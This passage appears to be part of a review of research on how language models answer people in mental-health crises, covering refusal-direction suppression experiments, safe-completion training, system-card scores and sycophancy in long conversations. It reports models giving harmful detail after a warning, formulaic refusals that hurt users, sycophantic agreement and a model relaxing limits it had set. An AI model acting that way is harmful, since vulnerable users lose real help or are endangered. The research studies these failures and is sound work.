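Goel and colleagues adapted their rubric from an existing one for chatbots that advise people caring for relatives. Several of the same people worked on the original rubric and the protocol, so both may rest on the same assumptions about what a good reply looks like. None of the 29 items covers whether the reply sounds sincere or whether the person would want to answer it.

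The other judge counted generic sympathy and bare referrals as refusals, so a model that recited a script should have scored badly. Yet Phi-4-mini's refusals on Reddit fell from 21.5% to 0.7% when it had both the label and the protocol. This is some separate evidence that the models responded to what people had written, at least as this judge rated them.

The 2% or 3% of replies that are still flagged may mostly be the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flagged each of the 29 rubric items once in a thousand times, it would still flag about 3% of perfect replies (1 − 0.999²⁹). The rubric also doesn't measure which of two good replies is better.

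The rubric may also miss faults that depend on where the person lives, such as the protocol's American phone numbers, which are of little use to someone posting from another country. The protocol probably improves the replies, since several of the faults it removes are serious, but the size of the improvement partly reflects the choice of rubric. Clinicians and people who have been suicidal could compare the replies without knowing which model had the protocol, and their preferences would be better evidence.

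### An internal pattern behind refusals

As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can average the activations for many harmful requests and for many harmless ones. The difference between the two averages is called the refusal direction. The model is generally more likely to refuse a message whose activations lie further along this direction.

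Goel and colleagues calculated the refusal direction for six open-weight models from ordinary harmful and harmless requests, leaving out any that mentioned suicide or self-harm. They then tested whether it predicted which disclosures a model would refuse. In Llama 3.1, a disclosure that the model explicitly refused lay further along this direction than one it answered in 88% to 93% of pairs, depending on the collection, compared with 50% expected by chance. In Phi-4-mini, this was true of 73% to 90% of pairs.

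The other four models refused too few disclosures for a thorough test. Gemma's direction worked well on the one collection where the team could check it. The direction for gpt-oss did no better than chance on one collection, but that result is based on only 20 refusals.

To test whether the pattern causes refusals or only predicts them, the team suppressed it in Phi-4-mini and Llama. They used all the disclosures that each model had originally refused and a similar number that it had answered. Explicit refusals fell from 19–31% to below 1%, while suppressing a random pattern of the same kind had little effect. These models therefore seem to refuse people in distress partly through the same mechanism that rejects harmful requests. This does not prove that the models represent a disclosure as a harmful request, since different kinds of message could trigger the same mechanism.

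Without that mechanism, the replies generally got worse. The share of flagged replies rose in five of the six comparisons and stayed level in the sixth. On the Reddit posts, it rose from 45% to 71% for Phi-4-mini and from 48% to 72% for Llama. Both models kept replying, but on all three collections they became less likely to name suicide or self-harm.

A developer therefore can't solve the problem just by making a model refuse less. Refusal training seems to have taught these models to stop when a topic is dangerous, but not how to respond to a person at risk. The protocol supplied some of that guidance. When the team gave Phi-4-mini the protocol and then artificially restored some of its tendency to refuse, refusals on Reddit rose from 1.7% to 10.5%. But the judge flagged only 3.7% of the replies, compared with 44.7% when the model had neither protocol nor label. Most of the benefit must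 have come from changes in how the model wrote, rather than from fewer refusals.

An exploratory analysis of 20 inattentive replies from three even smaller models is consistent with this. Concepts related to distress appeared in the models' activations, but apologies, hedging and stock phrases of support also strongly shaped the replies.

The suppression experiments used only two small models, chosen because they refused often. Restoring the tendency to refuse had no comparable effect in Llama, so even these two models may work differently from each other. The team also used data on refused disclosures to choose which part of Phi-4-mini to examine. When they repeated the analysis with a part chosen without such data, most of the results held.

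### When the signal is indirect

The posts in these collections often mention suicide or self-harm openly. In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2026) used a more varied set of messages. They worked with psychologists, practitioners and academics who had personal experience of mental illness to define six kinds of crisis: suicidal ideation, self-harm, acute anxiety, violent thoughts, substance abuse or withdrawal, and risky behavior. A seventh label covered messages that showed no crisis.

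The team collected about 239,000 messages from 12 public datasets and drew two random samples. Four experts labeled the first sample (206 messages) and agreed only moderately (Fleiss' kappa of 0.55). When one expert saw an anxiety crisis, another saw no crisis about half the time. The experts rarely confused suicidal ideation with anything else. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other, and it labeled the second sample (2,046 messages). The team dropped two messages that the model labeled inconsistently. Of the remaining 2,044, about 60% showed no crisis, 380 showed suicidal ideation, and 139 involved self-harm.

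Five models then answered every message three times, with no system prompt or earlier conversation. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer three times on a scale from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate), using criteria the experts had written for each kind of crisis.

| Model | Average score | Harmful answers, all messages | Harmful answers, self-harm messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 4.94 | 0.26% | At most 1.2% |
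| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.92 | 0.51% | 1.92% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 4.75 | 2.79% | 17.51% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.72 | 0.80% | 4.80% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.55 | 0.47% | 2.88% |

A model's average score is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Grok 4 Fast ranked third on average score, but it gave harmful answers to self-harm messages far more often than any other model. Its overall rate of harmful answers, 2.79%, is also misleading because most of the messages showed no crisis. Messages about suicidal ideation or self-harm made up only a quarter of the sample but received about 85% of its harmful answers.

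Many of the worst answers from Grok and Llama were partial refusals that opened with a warning and then gave detailed instructions. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that someone in crisis might take the opening as validation while still receiving the harmful content.

GPT-4o-mini had a different weakness. It often said it was sorry the person felt this way but couldn't provide the help they needed, and then recommended a professional. The judge typically gave these refusals 3 out of 5, and about 27% of GPT-4o-mini's answers to suicidal ideation fell in the middle of the scale. Under the experts' criteria, a formulaic refusal was thus inadequate but not harmful. The answers also tended to list American helplines, though the team ran the tests outside the United States.

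All five models did worse when people asked for information without stating their distress. They were more likely to give a neutral, factual answer without asking why the person wanted to know. Models could often identify such a message as a sign of crisis when the researchers asked them to classify it, but their replies did not reflect this. Goel's team found the same gap between recognizing a disclosure and responding well to it.

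The paper gives examples of these failures but no separate rate for indirect messages, so the size of the effect is unknown. In some examples, the user asks fairly openly for dangerous information. A typical content policy would forbid the answers, and better refusal training might prevent them. In others, the user writes a single ambiguous line, and even a clinician would need to ask a question before knowing whether anything was wrong.

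GPT-4o-mini was both a judge and one of the models tested. Its scoring doesn't seem to have been biased toward its own answers, which received its lowest average score. Its scores were within one point of the human raters' scores 84% of the time, while the two humans were within one point of each other 95% of the time. Rates of harm below 1% could therefore be somewhat wrong in either direction.

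### Plain facts for someone in distress

*Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses* (Moore, Grabb and colleagues, 2025) made this problem widely known with an earlier experiment testing whether language models could replace therapists. A psychiatrist on the team helped write ten short messages, two for each of five symptoms, including suicidal ideation and delusions. In one, the user mentions losing their job and then asks a factual question about their city. The question does not mention suicide, but the answer could help someone plan a suicide.

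The team sent the messages to GPT-4o and several Llama models, with instructions that summarized good practice in therapy. In some runs the message came partway through a real therapy transcript. GPT-4o sympathized with the user who had lost their job, suggested a mental health professional, and then supplied the facts. Noni, a chatbot on an emotional support platform, also expressed sympathy and gave the facts at once.

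The models responded appropriately to the two messages about suicidal ideation around 80% of the time. Sixteen human therapists responded appropriately 93% of the time, but that figure covers all ten messages, so it can't show how the models compare with therapists on suicidal ideation alone. Commercial therapy chatbots responded appropriately to about half of the ten messages.

The test used only two messages per symptom, so it demonstrated a weakness but didn't measure how common it was. Developers have since replaced all of these models. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an update to ChatGPT, and that the update had reduced unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. OpenAI measured this itself, against its own standards, but Arnaiz-Rodriguez's team also found GPT-5-nano considerably safer than GPT-4o-mini.

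The weakness persists. In August, Axios' *Study* (2026) reported on a much larger evaluation by Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behavior. Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between dozens of models and users with suicidal ideation, psychosis or mania. The leading models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly. But most were still too willing to help with some tasks, such as creative writing about suicide or a farewell note, when the user's distress should have been apparent.

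Transluce did not repeat Moore's ten messages, but it found a similar failure, in which the model completes the task and pays too little attention to the person who asked for it. Refusal training has worked better against open encouragement of suicide, which is easy to describe in a rule, than on writing tasks that are harmless for most people.

### When refusal itself does harm

The clinician in the eating disorder study rated every full refusal safe, but those ratings didn't cover how people feel when a chatbot refuses them. The ratings therefore don't show that a cautious developer should refuse whenever suicide comes up.

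For *Beyond the Single Turn*, Ningjing Tang and colleagues surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed 16 of the respondents. One user felt shame the first time a chatbot told her it couldn't talk about something. Another became angry and sad, and "felt like I was losing a friend". A third understood that the refusal was meant as a safety measure but still felt that nobody could help them. A professional warned that someone who already felt hopeless might conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me".

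Softer wording didn't always help. The user who had felt shame came to prefer blunt refusals because she could at least recognize them. When the chatbot gently changed the subject, she found it harder to tell what was happening. She was also wary of crisis lines, since a call can lead to a visit from the police.

Other evidence from the study supports refusing. Looking back, the user who had felt he was losing a friend thought ChatGPT had been right to send him for help, though he noted that he lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis center. Most of the professionals preferred a referral to a person over anything a chatbot might say. On a survey scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), users rated the effects of refusals 3.6 on average and professionals 4.1, both close to the neutral midpoint. Participants expected the long-term effects to be better than the short-term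 ones.

The ratings may be too negative, because the researchers took their examples of refusals from news stories and Reddit posts, where people mostly describe bad experiences. Only 13 of the 32 users had experienced a refusal themselves while seeking support. The study shows how a refusal can hurt someone, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

### Is refusal still the safest default?

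The formula for diet questions includes the loss to the many people who aren't at risk when everyone is refused. Nearly everyone who discloses suicidal thoughts is vulnerable, so that loss almost disappears here. The disagreement therefore depends largely on *R*, the harm that refusal does to a vulnerable person, and *H*, the harm that the answer does. Refusing is better than answering only if *R* is smaller than *H*.

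For some models, *H* may well be larger. Phi-4-mini's and Llama's replies scored worse on the rubric when the researchers suppressed their refusals. If a developer can't improve such a model, having it refuse and give a crisis number could be less dangerous than having it answer. The professionals who preferred a referral made much the same argument, since they couldn't predict what a chatbot would say or how a person in crisis would interpret it.

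But a developer can usually change what the model says. The protocol cut Llama's refusal rate on the Reddit posts from 12.9% to 1.4%, and the share of flagged replies from 56% to 3%. Compared with GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-nano gave people in crisis more support, fewer formulaic refusals and fewer harmful answers. Neither comparison shows a trade-off between engaging with people and keeping them safe.

Much of the apparent conflict also comes from treating a referral as a kind of refusal. The protocol's crisis reply is mostly a referral, giving the person someone to call but no advice, as the cautious professionals would want. Unlike a refusal, it also includes the reason for concern, a response to the person's distress, and a question about whether they are safe. California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, requires operators to refer users who express suicidal ideation to crisis services, which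 a chatbot can do while continuing the conversation.

However, the evidence for continued conversation that Judd's team summarizes comes from treatment by people, who can notice a change in someone's voice, call for help and repair the relationship afterwards. A chatbot that keeps someone talking might delay a call to a person who could do those things. None of these experiments tracked whether people contacted a crisis line, told a friend or just closed the chat window after a reply.

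## Training on the answer instead of the request, and safeguards around the model

In August 2025, OpenAI published safe-completion training, an alternative to refusal training that scores what the model writes. A model can get a high reward for withholding something dangerous while still helping the person who asked, much as it would under the clinicians' protocol for someone in crisis. Companies can also use controls around the model to change or block replies without retraining it.

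### How safe-completion training works

Yuan and colleagues based the method on deliberative alignment, an earlier OpenAI technique that teaches a model to reason about a written policy before it replies. Every practice request belongs to a safety category, such as privacy, that has its own policy. The team gives a model the request and the policy, tells it to consult the policy, and records its reasoning and answer. A judge model discards the unsafe answers. The team then trains the model to produce the remaining reasoning and answers from the requests alone, so that it learns to apply the policy without seeing it.

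Under deliberative alignment, the model decided whether to comply or refuse. Safe-completion training teaches it to choose among three kinds of reply:

- a direct answer, if the request is harmless
- a safe completion, which stays general and leaves out practical detail, if the policy restricts the content without banning it
- a refusal with redirection, which gives a short reason and suggests alternatives, if the model can't safely meet any part of the request

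Reinforcement learning then refines these habits. Two reward models read the request and the final answer, and each gives a score between 0 and 1. One scores safety, *s*. An answer that fully complies with the policy gets 1, a severe or definite violation gets 0, and a minor violation gets something in between. The other scores helpfulness, *h*. An answer can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by supporting the user's underlying well-being and goals, for example with a useful alternative. The total reward is the product of the two scores:

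reward = *h* × *s*.

The table applies the formula to four possible replies to a request for forbidden content. The scores are invented.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full help, seriously unsafe | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Useful help that partly violates the policy | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Safe alternative | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |

Because the formula multiplies the scores, no amount of helpfulness can make up for a severe violation. Adding them would give the seriously unsafe reply 1 and the flat refusal 1.1, almost the same reward. Multiplication also makes a flat refusal a poor choice whenever the model can offer something better, although the same refusal would have earned a high reward under refusal training.

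However, a reply with a small violation can still get a higher reward than the safe alternative. The third reply, with a helpfulness score of 0.9, does so if its safety score is above about 0.78 (0.7 / 0.9). The trained model's behavior therefore depends heavily on how strictly the safety reward model scores minor violations.

### Diet advice can earn the highest reward

Suppose someone with an eating disorder asks for a weight-loss plan without mentioning the illness, and the model gives accurate, standard advice. The advice does what the user asked, so *h* is 1. It breaks no policy, so *s* is also 1. The reward is 1 × 1 = 1, the highest possible, so training makes such answers more likely. This is an inference from the formula, not a result that Yuan and colleagues report.

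An answer gets a high helpfulness score if it does well on either kind of helpfulness. The definition of indirect helpfulness includes the user's well-being, but an answer that completes the task can score high without being good for the user. The kind of careful answer described earlier might get 0.9 for helpfulness because it seems slightly less complete. Training would then slightly favor the ordinary answer.

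A developer could reverse this preference by changing the policy. If unrequested weight targets counted as a minor violation, with a safety score of 0.8, an ordinary answer containing them would receive a reward of 0.8 and the careful answer 0.9. The model would learn to leave the targets out for everyone, including people who never disclose an illness. A reward that depends only on whether the model was right to answer can't teach this, because answering is right whether or not the answer includes the targets.

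When a user discloses an illness, the reward models can take it into account if the policy includes a rule for it. Under OpenAI's revised policy on illegal activity, for example, the model may describe in general terms how car thieves operate, but it should refuse to give even general information if the user clearly states an intention to cause harm. A rule for eating disorders could likewise classify ordinary diet advice as unsafe after a disclosure, though the model should then change its answer and keep talking to the person.

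### The experiments did not cover self-harm or eating disorders

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. In the controlled pair, both models resembled OpenAI's o4-mini and differed only in their safety training. The production pair consisted of o3, which had refusal training, and GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training. The production models also differed in design, data and general ability, so the controlled pair gives better evidence about the effect of safe-completion training.

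Each model answered each of about 9,000 prompts from real ChatGPT traffic four times. A model judge labeled every prompt as benign, malicious or dual-use (seemingly legitimate but able to serve a harmful purpose). It also marked each answer as safe or unsafe and scored the safe ones from 1 to 4 for helpfulness.

In the controlled pair, safe-completion training improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same on the others. Helpfulness rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than a point on malicious ones. Part of the gain on malicious prompts comes from the scale, on which a flat refusal scores 1 and a reply with safety education or general guidance on well-being scores 2, so a model could gain a point just by adding safety advice to its refusals. In the production pair, safety rose by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

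The team also had three to five people compare each pair's answers to 2,000 of the prompts, all about illicit behavior. The reviewers didn't see OpenAI's policy and didn't know which model wrote which answer.

| Model | Safety training | Answers rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair | Refusal | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled pair | Safe-completion | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | Refusal | 85% | 32% |
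| GPT-5 Thinking | Safe-completion | 90% | 56% |

The human ratings matter because the other results depend on a model judge applying OpenAI's own rules. The ratings suggest that a developer can replace many flat refusals with more useful replies without making the model less safe, at least for requests about crime.

More than half of the 9,000 prompts were about illicit acts, and the rest covered erotic content, hate speech and private data. The experiments don't test self-harm or eating disorders, and the method may work less well on those topics. An answer about explosives is dangerous mainly because of its detail, so a general answer is safer. Leaving numbers out of diet advice helps too, but a general remark that some foods are unhealthy can still become a rule for someone with anorexia.

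GPT-5 Thinking's mistakes were also less serious. On a separate set of 620 prompts about biological dangers, the judge rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. The judge based these ratings on the likelihood and severity of real-world harm, without access to the content policy. A developer could use a similar judge to look for answers about food that comply with the policy but are likely to hurt someone.

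### OpenAI's October 2025 update

OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5 Instant, on October 3, 2025, after the work with mental health experts described earlier. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the new version with the August 15 version. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's safety tests.) Each score is the share of replies that contained nothing OpenAI's policies disallow.

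| Test | August 15 | October 3 | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.273 | 0.926 | 90% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.976 | 95% |
| Self-harm: intent | 0.874 | 0.933 | 47% |
| Self-harm: instructions | 0.805 | 0.890 | 44% |

The mental health test has a misleading name. It covers only conversations in which the user shows signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, so the jump from 0.273 to 0.926 doesn't measure any change in how the model handles depression or eating disorders.

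OpenAI marked the August scores for mental health and emotional reliance with asterisks because it wrote those tests after releasing the August model and then went back and ran the model on them. It also built all the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly.

Choosing cases this way can exaggerate an improvement. Suppose two models each fail on a random 10% of conversations. If a developer builds a test entirely from the first model's failures, the first model will score zero and the second about 90%, though neither is better. The self-harm tests already existed when OpenAI released the August model, so the smaller gains on them are probably a better guide to how much the update helped.

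The self-harm result also depends on which conversations OpenAI used for testing. On the separate set that gave the 91% compliance rate mentioned earlier, the previous model scored 77%, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*.

None of these gains shows that safe-completion training works better than refusal training. Yuan and colleagues had already incorporated safe-completion training into GPT-5 in August, so both versions presumably had it. The paper's tests used GPT-5 Thinking, and the October update changed GPT-5 Instant, so the two models' training may have differed in other ways. But if the August version had safe-completion training, its score of 0.273 suggests that the method was not enough for conversations about psychosis and mania until OpenAI added examples and guidance from clinicians.

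These scores have a more basic problem as a measure of indirect harm. A reply passes if it contains nothing that OpenAI's policy disallows, so a model could give an indirectly harmful answer in every conversation and still score 1.0.

### Scores from later models

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and reported that it did better than earlier models on internal tests of self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance, according to Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release*. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August 2026 update to ChatGPT, compares several later versions. In the table's simulated conversations, a model plays a difficult user over several turns and adapts to each reply.

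| Test | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | GPT-5.6 Sol, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, standard test | 0.846 | 0.844 | 0.937 | 0.934 |
| Self-harm, simulated conversations | 0.816 | 0.839 | 0.967 | 0.901 |
| Self-harm, users under 18 | Not reported | 0.958 | 0.977 | 0.987 |
| Eating disorders, users under 18 | Not reported | 0.637 | 0.635 | 0.808 |

These scores can't be compared directly with the October 2025 series, because OpenAI changes its policies, graders and test conversations over time. OpenAI itself warns against direct comparisons between system cards. The 0.846 for GPT-5.3 Instant therefore isn't evidence that ChatGPT had become less safe since October, when the updated model scored 0.933 on one self-harm test.

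In the table, GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than the June model in simulated conversations about self-harm. The share of replies that broke a policy rose from 3.3% to 9.9%, an increase OpenAI describes as statistically significant. OpenAI still released the model. It had seen no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm in trials with real users, and it said it would investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results. Real users may behave less adversarially than the simulated ones. But the most dangerous conversations are rare, so a trial could also miss an increase that matters.

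OpenAI's models scored lower on eating disorders than on any of the other five categories tested for users under 18, both in June and in August. The August model still broke OpenAI's rules for teenagers in about 19% of the eating disorder cases, compared with about 1% of the self-harm cases. The cases are deliberately difficult, so teenagers don't receive bad answers this often in practice. But the gap fits the forum study, where models gave a lot of harmful advice about food.

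OpenAI also writes that it found no statistically significant differences from the GPT-5.5 models on the tests for under-18s. That is surprising because the eating disorder score rose by 17 points, and by a rough calculation, a rise that large would be significant unless the test had fewer than about 50 independent cases. Either the test is small, or the statement doesn't apply to every category.

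The card reports no eating disorder score for adults. OpenAI's rules on eating disorders are stricter for teenagers, so an answer that fails the test for a 17-year-old might be allowed for a 19-year-old with the same illness.

### Risk that appears only in context

By September 2026, OpenAI was testing for dangers that can't be seen in any single request. Its *Safety overview* (2026) says that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, is safer in severe scenarios where the risk "emerges from the broader context rather than an explicit request".

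OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the tests behind this claim, which use difficult conversations about self-harm and violence. Typically, no single message shows that the user may intend harm, but the whole conversation can. The model has to notice the signs and calm the situation. OpenAI also ran the tests with a safeguard called safety context, which combines warning signs from different conversations. OpenAI reports significant gains over earlier models on every set of tests.

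Safety context could help when people at risk make the same requests as everyone else. If someone mentions suicidal thoughts on Monday and asks an innocent-looking factual question on Thursday, a warning carried over from Monday would let the model recognize why the answer might be dangerous, which it couldn't do from Thursday's conversation alone. The safeguard can't help people who have never given a sign of risk or who use a new account.

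The tests still mainly measure whether a model can detect intent. Someone planning to hurt themselves has an intention that a model can try to detect from ambiguous messages. But a woman with anorexia who asks for healthy snacks may not intend to hurt herself. The model would have to recognize her illness, which these tests don't measure.

OpenAI also built its rules for teenagers into GPT-6 Astra's main training. Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol most in two of the six categories for under-18s, one of which was eating disorders. It was less likely than earlier models to refuse harmless requests or add unnecessary or judgmental caveats.

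OpenAI has continued to expand its testing. Its October system card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), has a section on a benchmark called MentalHealthBench, which the August card lacked. The newest card, *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), came out on November 17.

### Controls outside the model

OpenAI runs its standard safety tests on the model alone, without the safeguards that surround it in ChatGPT. A ChatGPT user may therefore get a different reply from the one recorded in testing. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* describes several of these safeguards. The company has expanded access to crisis hotlines, added reminders to take breaks during long sessions, and begun rerouting sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones.

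A crisis banner shows a phone number to someone who might not have asked for one, but it doesn't change the reply. If the reply contains a restrictive meal plan, the user gets both the plan and the number, as with a partial refusal. Switching to a safer model does change the reply, but only after a classifier detects a problem. An ordinary question about snacks probably won't trigger the switch.

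A system prompt applies to every conversation, so it doesn't have to detect signs of risk. A developer can use one to tell the model never to volunteer calorie figures, for instance, and can change the instruction without retraining the model. This is an easy way to give everyone the careful answer, if the model follows the instruction.

Age settings give the system information about the reader that isn't in the question. ChatGPT applies stricter rules on eating disorders and other topics to users known or predicted to be under 18, so a 15-year-old and a 40-year-old can get different answers to the same question about dieting. OpenAI also limits the sensitive content that teenagers see and gives parents tools to manage how their children use ChatGPT.

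But age is only a rough guide to vulnerability. Many people with eating disorders are adults, and a teenager whom the system mistakes for an adult loses the extra protection. A company could let adults turn on similar rules, which might suit someone in recovery, but people who don't think they are ill probably wouldn't use them.

### The same models in apps and through developer access

Most people use a model through its maker's own app or website. Other companies can connect their software to the model through an application programming interface (API), and then the protections in the maker's app may not apply. Cass, an outside company, added generative AI to Tessa. Many firms now build wellness apps, educational tools and games on models they didn't train.

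In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much models' answers differ between the public website and developer access. They used 30 questions about suicide, which 13 psychiatrists and psychologists had rated from very low to very high risk according to how dangerous a direct answer would be. In March 2026, they put each question to five models 100 times through the public website and 100 times through developer access with no system prompt, for a total of 30,000 answers.

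A model judge then classified each answer as direct if it gave specific information or guidance on the question. Refusals, generic safety messages and replies that only redirected the user did not count. Overall, 77.4% of answers through developer access were direct, compared with 62.2% in the apps. The table shows the combined results for the 11 most dangerous questions.

| Model | High risk: developer access | High risk: app | Very high risk: developer access | Very high risk: app |
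|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.3) | 61% | 41% | 0.2% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95% | 61% | 48% | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99% | 18% | 43% | 3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 65% | 85% | 16% | 14% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 38% | 17% | 0.2% |
| All five | 80% | 48% | 25% | 5% |

Models gave direct answers to very-high-risk questions about five times as often through developer access as in the apps. But there were only six of these questions, and the results depended heavily on wording. Three openly asked for help making a suicide attempt succeed, and the models answered them directly only 3 times out of 3,000 across both routes. The other three asked for technical facts that could serve the same purpose. Models answered those directly about 50% of the time through developer access and 9% of the time in the apps.

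One would expect this if refusal training had taught the models to recognize an openly harmful request but not a factual question on the same subject. The controls in the apps caught most of the factual questions. Cantor and colleagues can't say which control was responsible, partly because OpenAI and Meta don't publish their apps' system prompts.

Apps weren't always more cautious. Gemini answered high-risk questions more often in its app than through its developer service, and the researchers checked that the service's default filters weren't the cause. ChatGPT also gave direct answers to very-high-risk questions more often in the app (35 of 600 responses, compared with 1 of 600), though most of the 35 were to a single question.

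In Grok's app, a control that suppresses dangerous facts seems also to have suppressed advice that a suicidal person had asked for. Two of the questions asked for advice for someone with suicidal thoughts, and one of these came from the person having them. Grok answered both directly every time through developer access and never in the app. Its replies in the app may still have referred people elsewhere, but the judge would not count a referral alone as a direct answer. ChatGPT did better here than in the 2025 RAND study, answering the question about the best online resources every time, both in the app and through developer access.

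A direct answer isn't necessarily harmful, and the researchers didn't rate how dangerous the answers were. Some questions were about statistics that appear in public health reports. Among direct answers to the 11 most dangerous questions, 74% in the apps and 64% through developer access included a referral to a crisis service or professional. The judge was given each question's risk level but not the model or the route, and its judgments matched those of human coders on 96% of a sample of 300 answers.

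The results for developer access are also close to the worst case, because many companies write their own system prompts. Cantor and colleagues expect most outside products to fall between the two routes. The difference is partly intentional, since developers use direct access to adapt a model to their own purposes, and a service for clinicians may need direct answers. But a small company that makes a game for teenagers may not have thought about suicide. If a player tells one of the characters that they want to die, the model's own training may be the only safeguard on the reply.

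### A regression that a system prompt largely repaired

Anthropic reported a similar gap in one of its own models. Its *System Card* (June 2026) covers two versions of the model. Claude Fable 5 is available to the public, while Claude Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and is available only to selected partners. Anthropic tested Fable 5 through developer access without a system prompt, and also with the system prompt it uses on claude.ai.

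Anthropic tested Fable 5 on single messages about suicide and self-harm. It judged 99.34% of the model's replies to risky messages harmless without the system prompt and 99.95% with it. The prompt also raised refusals of harmless messages from zero to 0.45%.

Without a system prompt, Fable 5 behaved appropriately throughout only 58% of longer conversations, compared with 70% for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. With the prompt, Fable 5's figure rose to 96%. The margins of error for the first two figures are 13 to 14 points, so the apparent decline between models could be due to chance, but the improvement with the prompt could not.

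Anthropic's policy experts read the conversations and confirmed that the new model was slightly worse overall. It more often suggested substitutes for self-harm, a practice that clinicians dispute and that research hasn't shown to reduce the urge. It was also more likely to introduce a diagnosis, such as depression, that the user hadn't mentioned. As before, it sometimes agreed that self-harm was an effective way to cope, or supported a user's decision to avoid professional help. But it had improved at responding to users who said that nothing would ever change, acknowledging how they felt without agreeing with them.

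None of these faults requires a dangerous request. The model makes things worse by being too agreeable or too confident.

Before the release, Anthropic rewrote the system prompt to address each fault. The model was then less likely to suggest substitutes or introduce diagnoses. The prompt only partly stopped it from supporting users who wanted to avoid professional help, and had less effect on its tendency to agree that self-harm works. Anthropic says it may need to fix that tendency in training. Instructions seem to stop specific behaviors more easily than they change how readily a model agrees with people.

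The results for disordered eating followed the same pattern. Fable 5 gave harmful replies to 2.1% of risky single messages without the system prompt and 0.3% with it. The reviewers found the model slightly better than its predecessor overall, partly because it was less willing to idealize particular body types. But when users disclosed that they were restricting food, it brought up numbers about their bodies and diets more often than its predecessor did, mostly to persuade them that they were ill. Giving those numbers would still count as a serious risk under Wang's rubric. The system prompt largely corrected this too.

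Anthropic's figures seem hard to reconcile with those of Cantor's team, who tested the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6. On Anthropic's single messages about suicide and self-harm, that model's replies were harmless 99.65% of the time without a system prompt and 99.67% with one, so the route made almost no difference. Cantor's team found a very large difference between routes. However, the two tests used different messages, and Anthropic assessed whether a reply was harmful under its own standards, while Cantor's team assessed whether the model had given the information. A factual answer about suicide could pass Anthropic's test and still count as direct in the other, so a developer can miss answers that break none of its rules.

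Anthropic encourages other companies to add similar safeguards to products that people in distress might use. Some of the necessary instructions are easy to overlook. For example, the claude.ai system prompt instructs the model to refer people to the National Alliance for Eating Disorders, because the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) has discontinued its helpline. Without that instruction, the model may still give someone the NEDA number.

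## Harm that builds up over long conversations

Without a system prompt, Claude Fable 5 handled nearly all single messages about suicide and self-harm safely but did much worse in longer conversations. A long conversation gives a model more chances to make a mistake. Such a conversation can also hurt someone even if a reviewer would accept every reply in it.

A chatbot's replies can each be kind and still, together, help turn a passing worry into a settled belief. For example, a user might say that their friends seem tired of them, and the chatbot might reply that this must be painful. If the user returns to the subject thirty times over the next few weeks and gets a sympathetic reply each time, they may become convinced that it's true and stop answering their friends' messages.

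### How small agreements add up

In a December 2025 post about user wellbeing, Anthropic defined sycophancy as telling people what they want to hear instead of what is true or would help them. A sycophantic model flatters users and tends to give up correct positions when they disagree. Training on human preferences probably contributes to this, because people often prefer answers that agree with them.

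A rough calculation shows why such agreement is hard to spot in a single reply. Suppose someone is 20% sure that they are a burden to their family. They treat each sympathetic reply as weak evidence, 1.2 times as likely if the belief is true as if it is false. After *n* replies, the odds that they give to the belief are

0.25 × 1.2^*n*.

Suppose a user is 20% confident in a belief and treats each chatbot reply that agrees with them as evidence for it. In this invented example, one reply raises their confidence to 23%, which nobody would notice, but ten raise it to 61% and twenty to 91%. The user is making a mistake, since a chatbot that only repeats their view gives them no new evidence. But as they become more certain, they state the belief more firmly, and a sycophantic model then agrees more firmly too, which raises their confidence further.

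Repeated answers can do harm even when each one is accurate. For example, someone with an eating disorder may keep asking a model whether a food is allowed. Each answer might calm them, but the relief wears off and they ask again, and the repeated reassurance can strengthen a habit that treatment is meant to break.

Earlier replies also affect later ones, because a language model writes each reply as a continuation of the whole conversation, including its own words. If it has spent an hour praising a user's discipline, it is more likely to keep praising it than to suddenly express concern. When Anthropic's policy experts read test conversations with Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, they noticed that the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set, or helped before it had established what the user intended. They saw these patterns across several kinds of harmful request,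 not only in conversations about mental health.

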